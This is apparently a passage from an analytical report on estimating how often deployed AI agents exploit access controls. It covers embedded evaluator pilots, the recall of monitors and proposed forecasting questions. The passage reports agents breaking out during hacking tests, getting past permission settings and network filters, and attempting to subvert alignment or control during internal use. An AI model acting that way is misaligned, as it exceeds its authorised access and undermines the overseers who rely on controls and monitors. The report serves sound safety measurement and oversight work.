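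In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names four partners. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but reaches the same conclusion about access.

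| Evaluator | Subject | What it could inform |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, including one on how far AI speeds up AI research | Nothing about exploitation from that assessment |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Attempted subversion in training, tests and internal use | Attempts in internal use |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in the largest reinforcement learning run, and the quality of monitors | Attempts in training, and recall |
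| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of the company's alignment tests | How far to trust attempt rates from tests |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Little directly |

METR's planned study of OpenAI's monitors could change the estimate the most. If an operator had assumed 50% recall and METR found 5%, the estimate from 10 million clean internal runs would rise from 0.09 to 0.5 per million, even though the agents' behavior had not changed.

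*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes the work that comes closest to measuring the behavior itself. Six evaluators will spend four months at OpenAI and will examine, among other questions, whether models attempt subversion during internal deployment. The paper defines subversion as undermining the alignment or control of the model itself or its successors. An agent that uses a password with overly broad access to finish an expense report would probably not qualify, so ordinary exploitation could still be common even if the evaluators find no subversion.

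Publication terms limit how readers can use the results. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and to disclose their methods, findings and access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot that meets some of these conditions. Transluce, a nonprofit, takes no payment, controls its report and will disclose which access requests OpenAI declined. But it can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, and such models were behind most of the July incident.

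A report can also reach a clear conclusion without giving readers the numbers they need to update an estimate. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. For estimating p, a report that withheld the number of runs and the recall would be little more useful than a statement that things looked fine. None of these assessments covers customers' runs, so they affect an estimate for public deployment only indirectly.

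### Why another hacking-test incident would move it less

Evidence changes an estimate only to the extent that it is more likely under some rates than others. After the summer of 2026, another break-in during a hacking test would surprise few people. Suppose an operator thinks such an incident has a 95% chance of happening within a year if the rate in deployment is high, and a 90% chance if it is low. If the operator initially gave the high rate a 50% probability, the incident would raise that to only about 51%.

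Hacking tasks are also a small part of ordinary use. In the earlier reweighting example, blocked hacking tasks contributed about 3 of 154 harmful runs per million, so doubling the rate on those tasks would raise the total by only 2%. New incidents may also share a cause with old ones, just as the four incidents at Anthropic probably shared a cause.

If an agent broke out during a hacking test despite production safeguards and a firm prohibition in its instructions, an operator would have to raise the estimated attempt rate for ordinary work too. That estimate relies on the same measures, and the breakout would contradict the evidence that they greatly reduce attempts.

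### Questions that events can settle

Forecasts are most useful for updating an estimate when their questions match the event of interest and resolve soon. *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, has careful criteria, which include a company value above $10 billion and an agent that insiders started without meaning harm. Traders gave it 21% in the spring. However, its own example is an agent that irrecoverably deletes a database, so an accident could resolve it as yes. Manifold's *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data* is closer to agent-initiated exploitation, because it requires a deployed system to act without a person intending a major breach. It stands at 61% with very few traders, and it runs until the end of 2045, which is far too long to inform an estimate for next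 year.

Three questions that would be more useful are:

1. Will Anthropic, Google or OpenAI report that an agent using one of its released models got past an access control without authorization while working for a customer in 2027? The agent must have defeated a control that was in force, such as a permission setting or network filter, after an instruction or a refusal had shown that the action was out of bounds. The model's standard safeguards must have been on. Security tests, prompt injection and actions that a person ordered do not count. The run must take place between January 1 and December 31, 2027, and the company's own publications up to March 31, 2028, settle the question. Without such a report, the answer is no.
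2. Will any of these companies publish a count of agent-initiated exploitation in at least 10 million customer runs by December 31, 2027? The publication must state the definition, the number of runs, the number of confirmed cases (which may be zero) and a recall figure from planted or independently discovered cases. The company's website or a report by an outside evaluator settles the question.
3. Will Apollo Research report by September 30, 2027, that an OpenAI model attempted subversion during internal use? At least one case must come from real work, not from a test or red teaming. Apollo Research's public report on internal deployment settles the question. If there is no report by then, or if Apollo Research states that redactions or limited access prevented a conclusion, the question is void.

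An operator can work out in advance what each answer to the first question would imply. Suppose customers make a billion runs in 2027 and companies publish 1% of the qualifying events. If events are independent, the chance of a yes is nearly 100% at a rate of one per million runs, 86% at 0.2 per million and about 10% at 0.01 per million. A yes would count against the lowest rate but barely distinguish the other two. A no would be strong evidence against one per million if companies do publish 1% of events. If they publish only one in 10,000, the chance of a yes at one per million is about 10%, so a no would provide almost no evidence about the rate.
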